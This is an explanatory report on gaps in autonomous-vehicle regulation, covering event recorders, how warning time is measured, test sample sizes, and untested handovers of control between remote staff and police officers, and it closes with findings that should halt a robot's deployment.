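Recorders could supply much of the missing evidence. GlobalAutoRegs summarises recommendations for the UN recorder, which include logging when the system switches on or off and when it responds with a fallback. An investigator could use these times to look for a control gap. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the state's rules, describes a recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision. That recorder would not capture a bumpy transfer that ended without a crash, or what a car did after hitting someone, which is when the Cruise car caused part of the harm.

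The UN rules also allow manufacturers to measure warning time differently. The same group of countries points out that the text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation begins. If a car announces a motorway exit 30 seconds ahead and asks the driver to take over 20 seconds later, one manufacturer could report 30 seconds of warning and another 10. A British paper also identifies requirements in the rules that have no specific provision for assessing them.

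The number of test participants is also unsettled. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to use calculations to explain how many people they tested, and says they should not all be engineers. But another Commission proposal from the same day, on tests of the fallback response, removes references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

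### Missing tests for changes of role

California's rules define test drivers, passengers, remote assistants, remote drivers and first responders separately. The items on remote operations and on testing incident plans don't specifically require a test in which someone moves from one role to another. A company could therefore test its remote staff thoroughly without finding out whether a police officer can move the car while a remote assistant is still advising it.

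According to draft guidance on the UN rules, manufacturers may let a road-safety agent, such as a police officer, drive the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that switching the system off for this purpose can be an appropriate response. But the guidance on choosing test participants refers to two groups, people who could reasonably be expected to use the system and other road users. An officer who has never sat in the car doesn't clearly belong to either. The working group also listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version of the rules did not address.

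In the United States, NHTSA is considering voluntary guidance on emergency responders and remote assistance, with comments open until July 31, 2027. In the meantime, companies could run such a test themselves by blocking a closed street with a car and asking officers from another town to clear the street without a briefing. Observers would time the officers, then ask them and the remote staff separately who was in control.

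### Findings that should stop a deployment

Whatever the average results, a team should not deploy a robot if its tests show any of the following:

- The robot moved with nobody in control for longer than the team's limit.
- Someone without the authority to drive it gained control.
- Someone with that authority could not gain control in time, and the robot did not reach a safe fallback state.
- People near the moving robot repeatedly misjudged who was in control.
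- Urgent requests waited too long when many robots asked for help at once.
- The logs could not show who had control at each moment.
- The software's handling of transfers changed after the tests, and nobody repeated them.
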